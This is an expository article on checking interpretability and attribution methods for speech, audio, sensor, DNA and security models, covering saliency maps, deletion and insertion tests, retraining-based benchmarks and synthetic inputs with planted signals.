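# Evaluating interpretability methods on speech and other data that people cannot judge by eye

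## Why explanations of image models can be checked by eye and those of speech models cannot

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of it relies on attribution methods, which score each part of an input by its contribution to a model's output. In a photograph the parts are pixels or patches; in a recording they can be single values of the sound wave, stretches of time or bands of frequency. The scores can be laid over the input as colours to form a saliency map. Developers use these maps to catch models that have learned the wrong thing. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medical images, where a network trained on little data may pick up artefacts of image quality or annotation that happen to correlate with a diagnosis. A map can expose this only if it correctly shows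 what the model relied on, so the methods themselves need checking. Researchers could use their eyes to help check them on images, but they mostly cannot do so on speech, sensor signals, DNA or network traffic.

To check a saliency map, a person must identify what it highlights and judge whether that is a sensible basis for the model's output. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and the map highlights the ears and muzzle, anyone can do both at a glance. They recognise the ears and muzzle, and they know that these are a sensible way to identify a dog, while the lawn behind it would not be. Now suppose a network attributes a recording to one speaker among several thousand, and the map highlights a patch of the spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis, frequency on the other and energy shown as brightness. The patch runs from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds and from 2,000 to 3,000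 hertz. Most people can learn nothing from it beyond those coordinates. A phonetician may recognise the upper part of a vowel, but nobody knows offhand whether that is a good reason to name this speaker rather than another.

### From sound wave to spectrogram

A digital recording is a list of air pressure values measured by a microphone. At 16 kHz, a common rate for speech models, one second of sound is 16,000 values, which form a waveform when plotted against time. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a method that scores every input value returns tens of thousands of scores for a few seconds of speech. A single pixel means as little as a single pressure value, but neighbouring pixels can form something a viewer recognises, such as an ear, while neighbouring pressure values form only a wavy line.

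To make a spectrogram, a program cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows and measures how much energy each window holds at each frequency. Many models take a mel spectrogram, whose bands are wider at higher frequencies, roughly matching human hearing. The speaker-recognition network examined in *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) takes 80 bands by 200 time steps, or 16,000 cells, about as many as a thumbnail photograph has pixels. Software written for images will run on such an array unchanged, but the axes have different meanings. Moving a sound pattern up the frequency axis makes it a different sound, whereas a dog is the same dog anywhere in a photograph. Because of this difference, *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI* (September 2026) argues that approaches inherited from vision need separate study on audio.

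Spectrograms show some properties of speech more clearly than others. Phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another, appear as visible patterns. In *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2020) averaged the stretches of spectrogram that mattered to a speech recogniser's predictions, as part of a method for profiling neurons. The resulting patterns resembled those in a phonetics textbook. Vowels have strong bands called formants, which are resonances of the throat and mouth. The vowels of "odd" and "at" share a band near 700 hertz, but the next one up is near 1,200 hertz for "odd" and 1,900 for "at". For the consonant "t", energy occurs at all frequencies at one moment.

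A speaker's identity has no single place in a recording. Stevens, in *Sources of Inter- and Intra-Speaker Variability*, traces it to anatomy. The mass, elasticity and shape of the vocal cords affect the pitch of every voiced sound and the balance between its low and high frequencies. Between groups of speakers, that balance can differ by as much as 10 decibels around 2,500 hertz. A vocal tract that is smaller in all dimensions raises all the formants roughly in proportion. The teeth and palate affect consonants such as "s", and the nasal cavity affects "m" and "n". Pitch also shifts with mood, tending to rise with fear and anger and to fall with sorrow. Li and colleagues conclude that speaker traits spread over nearly all frequency bands and stretches of time, which makes them hard to locate.

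### How attribution methods produce their scores

The simplest method computes how strongly the output f changes with one input value xᵢ, measured by the size of the partial derivative |∂f/∂xᵢ|. This gradient measures sensitivity at a single point, and in deep networks it changes erratically. When Samek and colleagues fed successive video frames of a weightlifter to an image network, the gradient changed much faster than the output.

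Integrated gradients steadies the measurement by averaging. The user picks a baseline input b, such as a black image or silence, moves in small steps from b to the real input x, and collects the gradients on the way:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

The scores Rᵢ add up to the difference between the output for x and the output for the baseline b. They depend on the baseline, and it is not obvious what a neutral baseline would be for sound.

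Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the neurons one layer down in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons below it in the same way, and so on down to the input. In the basic version, neuron j with activation aⱼ and connection weight wⱼₖ receives the fraction aⱼwⱼₖ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ of the relevance of neuron k. Apart from constant terms in the network, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Samek and colleagues compare this to the conservation of current in an electrical circuit.

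Class activation maps apply to convolutional networks, whose layers hold stacks of small maps called channels, each of which responds to some pattern wherever it occurs. Grad-CAM gives every channel Aₖ a single weight, the average gradient of the class score y over all positions in the channel, and adds the weighted channels together, keeping only positive totals:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j),  S(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j))

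Here Z is the number of positions. Layer-CAM does not average the gradients but weights each position of each channel by its own gradient, if that gradient is positive. So it can give one region of a channel more weight than another, which Grad-CAM cannot. Either map has only the resolution of the layer it comes from. In Li and colleagues' study, the network's last block has 10 by 25 positions for a spectrogram of 80 by 200 cells, so one position corresponds to roughly eight bands and eight time steps.

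LIME uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It makes many copies of an input with some parts switched off, records the output for each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Each part's weight in the linear model is its score. In a photograph, the parts are patches of similar pixels. Sound has no ready-made equivalent, and audio versions of LIME differ in how they divide the input. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) describes two of these versions. SLIME cuts the spectrogram into predefined blocks of time and frequency, while audioLIME separates the recording into its sound sources and scores those.

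SHAP approximates Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. The players are the n parts of the input and the payoff v is the model's output when only some of the parts are present. The score of part i is the difference it makes on joining, averaged over every possible set S of other parts:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The number of sets doubles with each added part. In *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition*, Markert, Parracone and colleagues (2022) worked with a recogniser that takes in 19 time steps of 26 numbers each. This input has 494 parts and therefore 2^494 sets, so they had to estimate the values from random samples.

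Most of these methods come from work on images. Gradient maps, LRP and class activation maps began there. LIME was used early on for text as well as images, and integrated gradients and SHAP can in principle be applied to any suitable model. Krug and Stober say the work has concentrated on images because their features are easy to interpret visually.

### Image methods applied to speech

Researchers who applied these methods to sound could no longer check the results by eye. Li and colleagues argue that humans cannot "see" speech, so they can hardly interpret a saliency map of a speech signal or judge its quality. They object that earlier studies of speaker recognition assumed the visualisation tools were correct and drew conclusions about the networks from them. Their own maps for single speakers separated speech from silence but showed no other clear pattern in time and frequency. To find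 out which method to trust, they had to build recordings for which they knew the right answer. Paissan and colleagues add that image classification often concerns an object against a clean background, where a highlighted region is self-explanatory. Because this is not true of a mel spectrogram, they propose that people listen to the explanation instead.

Markert and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they applied gradient saliency, LRP and SHAP to one recogniser, DeepSpeech, on 360 ordinary speech recordings. They illustrate the results with one sentence, "it has been mentioned but the article is not mine", and report that the same patterns hold for the recordings in general. The recogniser's input is a set of 26 coefficients per time step that summarise the shape of the spectrum. Gradient saliency put most weight on the lowest and some of the highest coefficients. LRP put nearly all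 of it on the lowest ten. SHAP spread the weight evenly over the coefficients but concentrated it at certain times, with a visible difference between letters and the spaces between words. If the input had been a photograph, a reader would have had an opinion about which picture was best, but a reader cannot tell that from these three pictures. Markert and colleagues preferred LRP because it is fast and gives much detail, although neither quality is evidence that the scores are right.

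They attribute the trouble to the lack of a ground truth, which they describe as knowledge of which features are relevant to the human and should be relevant to the system. This seems to confuse what a human listener relies on with what the network relied on, and only the second could show that an explanation of the network is correct. Samek and colleagues describe the obstacle more exactly when they say that an expert would have to understand how the network decides before writing down the true explanation.

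Researchers have nevertheless continued to judge explanations by eye. *Towards Interpretability in Audio and Visual Affective Machine Learning* (Johnson, Hakobyan and Drimalla, 2023) reviewed 29 studies of models that recognise emotion and related states from faces and voices. Many of those studies judged interpretability by inspecting a handful of explanations, though most concerned faces, where inspection is at least somewhat useful. For audio, *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) finds that existing studies still rely mainly on inspecting saliency maps over spectrograms, although the methods disagree with one another. Later that year, *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) reported that most audio methods still explain predictions by spectrogram regions, waveform segments or numerical features.

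### Degrees of inspectability

People can inspect audio data by listening to it. If a classifier detects a barking dog in a street recording, a person can play the part marked by the explanation and hear whether it contains the bark, so they can both understand the explanation and judge it. *Audio Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of the field, argues for explanations in sound on such grounds, since visual ones can require expertise. Listening helps less with speaker recognition, where a person who plays the marked fragment may hear a piece of a vowel but still be unable to judge whether it helps identify the speaker.

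Some people can also read spectrograms. In *Formalizing Knowledge Used in Spectrogram Reading*, Lamel (1988) gave five trained readers spectrograms of consonants such as "p" and "d", cut from continuous speech by 299 talkers together with the neighbouring sounds. The readers named the right consonant 73 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the context, compared with 85 to 97 percent for people who listened to the same material. *Seeing isn't Hearing*, by Loakman, James and Lin (2025), gives weaker evidence that people can do this. One trained phonetician, an author of the paper, picked the right word out of four for 75 of 100 spectrograms with waveforms, where guessing would give 25. The words were synthetic and spoken in isolation, which makes the task easier than reading natural speech. Loakman, James and Lin expect that lay readers would do no better than chance, but they did not test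 any.

Loakman and colleagues tested several open models that take both images and text, and these scored around chance without special training. Training on the task raised their scores, but the trained models showed no statistically significant benefit from having the picture. They left out the larger reasoning models, so the result is weak evidence about the best current systems. Still, one cannot simply give the map to a model of this type and trust its description.

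How well people can read a spectrogram can depend on what they want to learn from it. Trained readers have a poorer record at identifying who spoke than at identifying what was said. *Speaker identification by speech spectrograms* (Bolt, Cooper and colleagues, 1973) reviewed research in which people compared spectrograms to identify speakers, and repeated an earlier conclusion that science had not established how reliable the practice was under practical conditions.

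Explanations of other kinds of data can also be hard to check by eye. A cardiologist can say whether a highlighted wave in an electrocardiogram is a sensible sign of a known heart disorder. If a network predicts something that cardiologists don't look for in the tracing, she can still name the wave but has no basis for judging whether it should matter. Raw DNA data is a long string made up of four letters, and a highlighted run of forty letters looks like any other. A geneticist can look the run up in a database, but she is then relying on earlier findings rather than on what she sees. The bytes of network traffic mean little to the eye or ear, and when the content is encrypted, an expert may be no better able to interpret them than anyone else. Even with a table of named quantities, how much a reader understands depends on what they know. Samek and colleagues explain a prediction of the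 strength of concrete, and remark that everyone understands "cement" and "water" but perhaps only a specialist understands "blast furnace slag".

### Faithfulness, plausibility and reliability

Faithfulness, plausibility and reliability are easy to confuse. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model actually used, and plausible to the degree that it agrees with what people expect to matter. A method is reliable to the degree that it gives the same answer when someone repeats it under similar conditions. Shen and colleagues take the term "reliability" from measurement theory, where it is paired with validity, which is whether a procedure measures what it is supposed to measure. For attribution, validity largely coincides with faithfulness. The literature does not always use the terms this way. Li and colleagues call a visualisation "reliable" when it finds the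 regions that matter to the network, which is faithfulness in the terms used here.

Suppose a program ignores the network and traces the outlines in a photograph. Given a picture of a dog, it draws ears, eyes and a muzzle, and most viewers would accept the drawing as an explanation of the label "dog". The program is perfectly reliable, because it draws the same thing every time, but entirely unfaithful, because it would produce the same drawing for a network that recognises dogs by the lawn. Real explanation methods can have a similar problem. Paissan and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and others, who randomised the weights of networks and found that some gradient-based maps still behaved much like edge detection.

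Checking by eye is therefore not sufficient for images either. It tests only whether an explanation is plausible, and an implausible map could mean either that the method has failed or that the model has learned something odd. Explanations of speech models can't be checked even in this limited way, but they may still give people some of the same reassurance. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* repeats a warning from speech forensics that visually convincing maps are not necessarily correct.

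The opposite mismatch can also occur. Samek and colleagues took a photograph that a network had correctly labelled "greater Swiss mountain dog" and removed the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest, filling the gaps from their surroundings. Removing a tenth of the pixels took away most of the network's score, but the picture still looked almost intact to a person. Integrated gradients had found pixels that the output depended on, though not the whole pattern that makes up the dog. Its maps were also the hardest to take in, judging roughly by the size of the compressed image files. They averaged 5,795 bytes on one network, compared with 698 for a method that covers one patch of the photograph at a time and records the drop in the score.

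## Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes the highest-ranked parts of an input and records the fall in the network's score, as Samek and colleagues did with pixels from the photograph of the mountain dog. Researchers can apply the same procedure to speech, machine noise or program code because it does not require anyone to recognise anything in the input. The result is hard to interpret because it depends on the ranking, on what replaces the removed parts and on how many other parts carry the same information.

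### The procedure and its variants

The tester first ranks the n parts of an input by their attribution scores. She replaces the top-ranked part with a replacement value, such as silence, and runs the model again. Then she replaces the second part as well, and continues until nothing of the original remains. Let xₖ be the input with its k top-ranked parts replaced, and f(xₖ) the model's score for the class it originally chose. The average over all steps is the area under the curve:

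D = [1/(n + 1)] × Σₖ f(xₖ),  k = 0, 1, …, n

A low D is good because it means the score fell soon after the supposedly important parts were replaced. When an input has thousands of parts, testers replace them in batches. The insertion test, in which a high average score is good, starts with an input made entirely of replacement values and restores the original parts, most important first.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) defined both tests for images in *RISE*. They objected to the older practice of checking whether a map falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object, because a network may use the road to recognise a car. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) traces an earlier score, the area over the perturbation curve, to Samek and others. This score averages the drops f(x₀) − f(xₖ), so over the same steps it equals f(x₀) − D. The paper also extends both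 tests to models that output a quantity instead of a class.

A method can do well on deletion and badly on insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion because the first altered inputs stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from a black image, which is far from it. The paper also reports that maps with widely spread scores do better on insertion because they add useful secondary information early. On time series, *TimeREISE* (2022) reports that its own method does best on deletion, but that noisy, spiky gradient maps are better suited to insertion.

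Three related scores skip the ranking and make a single cut. The tester keeps only the part of the input that the map marks and compares the model's probability for its original class before (yᵢ) and after (oᵢ), over N inputs:

Average drop = (100/N) Σᵢ max(0, yᵢ − oᵢ)/yᵢ

Average increase = (100/N) × (number of inputs with oᵢ > yᵢ)

Average gain = (100/N) Σᵢ max(0, oᵢ − yᵢ)/(1 − yᵢ)

If the probability goes from 0.8 to 0.6, the drop is 25 percent. If it goes from 0.8 to 0.9, the input counts as an increase, and the gain is 50 percent because the probability rose by half of the possible 0.2. A map that marks the whole recording has an average drop of zero, so the average drop means little unless the tester also knows how much each map marks. Paissan and colleagues use these scores for their listenable maps.

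### Spoken digits with samples set to zero

Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) ran a deletion test on speech in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*. For such experiments they collected AudioMNIST, a dataset of 30,000 recordings in which 60 speakers each say every digit in English 50 times. One of their networks takes the waveform as 8,000 pressure values, or samples, and identifies the digit correctly in 92.53 percent of test recordings. They set a growing share of the samples to zero, choosing them at random, by loudness (largest absolute value first), or by relevance according to LRP.

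Setting 1 percent of the samples to zero left accuracy at 92 percent when the samples were chosen at random, 85 percent when they were the loudest, and 77 percent when they were the ones LRP ranked highest. One percent is at most 80 samples, which would last a hundredth of a second if they were adjacent. Compared with random choice, LRP lowered accuracy by a further 15 points, but the loudness ranking, which can be computed without the network, lowered it by a further seven. Only the remaining eight points are evidence that LRP found something about this network beyond the fact that loud samples matter. If Becker and colleagues had compared LRP only with random choice, a method that simply returned the loudness of each sample would have looked like a fair explanation.

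Ranking samples by loudness may do well because the network relies on loud samples. Becker and colleagues suggest that the network mainly follows the envelope, the outline of the waveform. Zeroing scattered samples leaves enough of their neighbours to preserve the outline, while zeroing the peaks destroys it. However, zeroing a loud sample also changes the input more than zeroing a quiet one, whatever the network relies on. A deletion test on audio therefore needs a comparison ranking computed from the signal alone, and loudness is the obvious candidate.

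In *A Functional Information Perspective on Model Interpretation*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2022) deleted audio samples from the least important to the most important, so that a good ranking keeps accuracy high. Their network recognised 35 spoken words. They set between 10 and 90 percent of each recording to zero and compared their method with three that average over noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad takes the mean of the gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared the mean of their squares, and VarGrad their variance. The area under the accuracy curve was 51.70 for their method, 39.95 for VarGrad, 37.55 for SmoothGrad and 34.11 for SmoothGrad-Squared.

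They also measured how often the network kept its original answer, right or wrong. This is a better test of faithfulness than accuracy, because a good explanation of a mistake should mark the parts of the input that led to it, and keeping those parts does not improve accuracy. Their method had a larger lead on this measure, scoring 76.28 against 49.19 for VarGrad. Their comparison did not include a loudness ranking. This omission matters because their method weights gradients by the covariance of the data, which is larger where recordings tend to be loud.

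On small photographs, SmoothGrad-Squared ranked second of the four methods by accuracy (54.35), but it ranked last on speech. The networks and the data both differed, so the change in rank may not be due to sound itself. Still, the result shows that a ranking of methods on images can fail to hold for speech.

### Single words in running speech

In a sentence, the model gives an answer for every word, and noise that hides one word can hide its neighbours too. Trinh and Mandel (2020), in *Large scale evaluation of importance maps in automatic speech recognition*, devised a score for this case. Each of their maps marks the points of the spectrogram that a recogniser supposedly needs for one target word. They test it twice, with white noise as the replacement value. First they cover everything except the marked points. If the map is right, the recogniser should still get the target word and lose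 the others. Then they cover only the marked points, which should have the opposite effect. The score is

(a − o)/q + (o′ − a′)/r

In the first test, a is the accuracy on the target word, o is the average accuracy on the other words, and q is the share of the sentence's energy left uncovered. In the second, a′ and o′ are the same two accuracies, and r is the share of energy under the noise. If a map leaves 20 percent of the energy uncovered, and the recogniser gets the target word right 70 percent of the time and the other words 10 percent of the time, the first term is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.2 = 3.

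They applied the score to 100 sentences from recorded meetings, all of which the recogniser transcribed perfectly without added noise. One set of maps came from their own "bubble" method, which covers a sentence in noise with randomly placed oval holes, repeats this 1,000 times, and marks the points whose audibility correlates with correct recognition of a given word. The baseline marked the high-energy points within that word's time span. They found the time span by forced alignment, which automatically matches the words in a transcript to the times when they occur.

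The bubble maps scored 6.5 and the baseline 4.7, each at its best threshold. When noise covered the least important 89 percent of the energy, the recogniser got the target word right 29 percent of the time with the bubble maps and 22 percent with the baseline. The baseline is demanding because it accounts for loudness and the position of the word. As with the digits, the explanation method beat it by a modest margin.

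Two features of the test favour the bubble maps. First, it partly repeats the procedure that produced them, which added white noise to the same sentences and recorded the same recogniser's answers. Second, it divides by energy, which raises the score of maps that cover little energy. The best bubble score came at a significance threshold of 4.64 × 10⁻⁸, close to the strictest tested. However, one bubble map let the recogniser identify "actually" from a region between 400 and 3,200 hertz where the clean recording had little energy, so a loudness ranking would have missed that region.

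### Frequency bands in machine sounds

*A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, from January 2026, removes whole frequency bands. Its model detects faults in 14 types of machine, including fans, gearboxes and toy trains, by giving each sound recording an anomaly score. The researchers divided the range up to 8,000 hertz into five equal bands. For each recording, they averaged an attribution method's relevance over each band, then set the band to zero and measured how much the anomaly score changed. They compared the average relevance with the score changes using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both rank the bands in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

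The overall correlation was 0.884 for occlusion, 0.536 for Grad-CAM, 0.530 for integrated gradients and 0.400 for SmoothGrad. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records the change in the output, which is almost the same operation as the test, and the researchers acknowledge that the test favours it. The same concern applies to the bubble maps and to RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, which scores pixels by blacking out random parts of the photograph and did well when they tested it by blacking out pixels. The comparison among the other three methods is more informative, but their results also varied widely. Grad-CAM's correlation was 0.922 on the toy car and −0.253 on the toy train.

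Two details reduce confidence in the numbers. The paper describes retraining the model after each band is removed in one place and masking the band only at test time in another, which are different experiments. The significance values are also hard to reconcile with the correlations. For the bandsaw, a correlation of 0.640 comes with p = 0.120 and one of 0.090 with p below 0.001, although all machines had the same number of test recordings.

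The study also illustrates that a model can rely on input that does not help it. In a separate experiment, the researchers measured the chance that the model gives a faulty recording a higher anomaly score than a normal one. On one set of machines, removing the lowest band reduced this chance from 73.5 to 63.0 percent, while removing the highest band raised it to 76.8 percent. If the model uses both bands, a faithful explanation should mark both, including the one that misleads it.

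### Six criteria for security software

An analyst who wants to know why a program flagged an app as malware cannot take in its thousands of features at a glance, as with sound. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) tested six attribution methods on four security systems. Two of the systems detect malicious Android apps, one detects malicious PDF files and one detects vulnerable source code. Five of the methods are familiar from work on images or speech. The sixth, LEMNA, resembles LIME but combines several linear models and was designed for security data.

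The first criterion, descriptive accuracy, is a deletion test. The others are sparsity (few features get high scores), completeness (the method gives a usable explanation for every input), stability (the share of top features that recur when the method runs again on the same input), efficiency (explanations arrive fast enough for an analyst) and robustness (an attacker cannot separate the explanation from the prediction). The table gives averages over the four systems.

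| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

The additional criteria catch faults that a deletion test can miss. For one malicious app, LRP gave 14 features a score above 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, while LEMNA gave 2,048, too many for an analyst to check. For a harmless app, SHAP returned only zeros. LIME, LEMNA and SHAP learn from randomly altered copies of the input, and some of those copies must change class. Removing features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious, so these methods usually have no change in class to learn from. Warnecke and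 colleagues judged all six methods weak on robustness, based on published attacks rather than attacks of their own.

They recommend integrated gradients and LRP. The deletion scores support this, but the stability scores are weaker evidence than they look, because gradients, integrated gradients and LRP involve no randomness and so always score a perfect 1.000. The random methods may also have done poorly partly because their samples were small. LIME and LEMNA used 500 altered copies, even for apps with up to 520,000 features.

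*A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) applies the same six criteria to network traffic but tests some of them differently. It removes features according to a single ranking for the whole dataset, which tests whether the features matter in general, not whether the explanation of a particular prediction is right. Its completeness test changes the top two features in small steps to see whether the explanation changes. Scores with the same label in the two studies are therefore not necessarily comparable.

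### Redundant cues

Suppose a model takes three inputs and computes f = max(x₁, x₂), ignoring x₃, and that x₁ = x₂ = 1. In a recording, x₁ and x₂ could be two cues, either of which is enough for the answer, and x₃ could be a stretch of sound that doesn't affect it. Occlusion removes one part at a time, here by replacing it with zero. Removing either cue alone leaves the output unchanged, so occlusion would score both cues at zero, the same as the irrelevant x₃.

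A deletion test works better if it continues until every input is removed. If the ranking is x₁, x₂, x₃, the outputs are 1, 1, 0, 0, with an average of 0.5. If it is x₁, x₃, x₂, they are 1, 1, 1, 0, with an average of 0.75. The lower average correctly goes to the ranking that puts both cues ahead of the irrelevant input. But the output is still 1 for both rankings after the first removal, so a tester who stopped there would see no difference and might conclude that x₁ does not matter. The insertion test gives 0, 1, 1, 1 for both rankings, so it cannot distinguish them.

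Now let x₁ be 1.01 and x₂ still 1. The output comes from x₁ alone, and the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for the other two. The gradient describes this computation accurately, but it ties x₂ and x₃, so chance decides which one the tester removes second and whether the deletion score is good or bad. To score well reliably, a method must also find the cues that the model would use once others are removed, which goes beyond explaining what the model just did.

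Real recordings contain much redundancy. When Becker and colleagues trained their waveform network to recognise the speaker's gender instead of the digit, they could set more than half the samples to zero at random before accuracy began to fall. For a task like this, we can learn little about the ranking from a curve that stays flat at first.

### Masked inputs are unlike the training data

The main objection to deletion tests is that a recording with parts deleted is unlike anything the model was trained on. If the score falls, the model may have lost information it relied on, or it may be reacting unpredictably to an unfamiliar input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this second effect can be. Their image network was right 76.68 percent of the time on ordinary photographs. When they replaced a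 random 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. They then trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, and these were right 63.53 percent of the time. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, so the first network's accuracy fell mainly because the damaged photographs were unlike its training data.

It is especially hard to choose a harmless replacement value for sound. Real speech contains silences, between phrases and just before a "t", so an added silence can be evidence for the wrong sound. Cutting abruptly to silence also produces a click, which looks much like the "t" itself on a spectrogram. Noise adds energy that was not there, and a burst of hiss can resemble an "s". The same ranking can therefore give different curves with silence and with noise. Zero means silence in a waveform, but Becker and colleagues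 subtract the average training spectrogram before feeding spectrograms to their other network, so a zero there would mean average loudness. The choice is easier for program code, which has an instruction that does nothing. Warnecke and colleagues used that instruction as the replacement value for one of the Android systems.

Petsiuk and colleagues found no universal way to replace pixels in images either. They warn that a network may label an oval patch on a plain canvas "balloon" because of its outline. For insertion they therefore started from a blurred copy of the photograph, which raised the scores of all methods. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Reporting results for several replacement values at least shows whether the ranking of methods depends on the choice.

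### Retraining, realistic replacements and what they cost

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which uses retraining to keep the altered images from confusing the network. The tester computes an attribution map for every image in the training and test sets and replaces the top-ranked fraction of pixels in each. She then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If accuracy still falls, the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image does not.

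After retraining, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that passes only positive signals backward) did no better than random choice and often did worse. They also did no better than a simple edge detector. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than both random choice and the edge detector. Without retraining, all the basic methods had appeared to work.

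Retraining requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Retraining also doesn't solve the problem of redundant cues, since the new network can learn to use whichever cue remains, and it changes what the test measures. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on attribution for images, points out that ROAR evaluates a series of new models, so its scores reflect where the key information lies in the dataset more than they reflect the original model.

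Hooker and colleagues defend ROAR with an artificial example. They generated data with 16 numbers per case, of which only four carry information about the label, and ranked the other 12 as most important. Removing these 12 without retraining quickly reduced accuracy, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, as in ROAR, accuracy did not fall until the informative numbers were removed too. They conclude that only ROAR exposed the bad ranking. But by their own formula, all 16 numbers share a common noise, and the original model can use the 12, known as suppressor variables, to cancel that noise in the other four. The original model did rely on the 12, so the test without retraining was the better way to evaluate an explanation of that model.

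A second problem is that the gaps can carry information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution map marks the object, and the tester removes it. The retrained network can still get the answer from the position of the gap. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. The same could happen with speech if the maps for one word always marked its beginning and the maps for another always marked its end.

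*Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) applied ROAR to recordings of the brain's electrical activity and compared the results with random removal. It chose what to remove using average relevance maps, apparently a separate one for each emotion in each group of participants. If so, all recordings of one emotion within a group had the same gaps, and a retrained network could have classified the emotions from the gaps alone.

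Rong and colleagues propose filling the gaps so that they are hard to detect. Their method, ROAD, estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. They report that the results then depend much less on whether the tester removes the most or the least important pixels first. They also report that retraining makes little difference, and skipping it saves up to 99 percent of the computation.

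Realistic filling can put back what the tester meant to remove. In the example with f = max(x₁, x₂), a program that has learned that the two cues usually agree would fill in x₁ = 1 from x₂. When a gap in a recorded vowel lasts only a few milliseconds, the sound on either side is enough to restore the vowel. A longer gap needs a model that generates plausible speech, and that model might supply a different phoneme, which would be evidence for a different answer.

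A better ROAR or ROAD score does not guarantee a better explanation. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) smoothed finished attribution maps for images, either by blurring them or by spreading each local maximum over its surroundings. Neither operation uses the network or the image, so neither can add information about how the network decides. Yet, depending on the operation, smoothing improved the ROAR score in 74 to 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 76 to 78.

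They trace this to the shape of the removed region. On photographs of birds, removing half the pixels at random and retraining left an accuracy of 71 percent, but removing one random rectangle of the same area left 28 percent. A network can reconstruct scattered pixels from their neighbours but not a missing block. The same probably holds for sound, given how little Becker and colleagues' random gaps affected accuracy. A method that marks long stretches of a recording would then beat one that marks isolated samples even if both chose what to mark at random, so the random baseline should remove stretches of the same length as the method does.

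## Test inputs built so that the right answer is known

Even if a tester fills the gaps in a deletion test carefully, nobody knows which parts of a natural recording the model needed. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the inputs themselves. They put the only information about the class in a place they choose, use a method to explain the model's answer, and measure how much of the explanation falls on that place. Like a deletion test, this suits speech, sensor signals and DNA. With DNA, for instance, a tester can insert a motif, a short run of letters that a particular protein binds to, into a random string. The approach works only if the model relies solely on what the researchers planted, which is hard to guarantee.

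### Planting a signal and scoring the map

Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, describes a software package that follows the usual recipe for time series, which are measurements taken at successive moments, such as a heart tracing. Each artificial series is a sum:

x = n + f

Here n is a background, such as random noise, and f is a pattern that differs between the classes, such as a bump for one class and a burst of oscillation for the other. The pattern is zero outside a window of time, which can fall at a different place in each series so that a network cannot learn the classes from position. The package records where the window fell. The researcher trains a network on such series, checks that it classifies new ones accurately, and applies the attribution method. If only the pattern separates the classes, an accurate network must have used it.

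One common score is relevance mass accuracy, the share of all relevance that lies inside the window W:

M = Σ_{i∈W} Rᵢ / Σᵢ Rᵢ

Suppose a series has five time steps, the window covers the second and third, and the attribution scores are 0, 5, 2, 3 and 0. Then M is (5 + 2)/10 = 7/10. A map that gives every step the same score would get 2/5, the window's share of the series, so M means little without the window's size. Relevance rank accuracy uses only the order of the scores. It takes the k highest-scoring steps, where k is the number of steps in the window, and calculates the fraction that lie inside the window. Here the top two steps are the second and fourth, so the result is 1/2.

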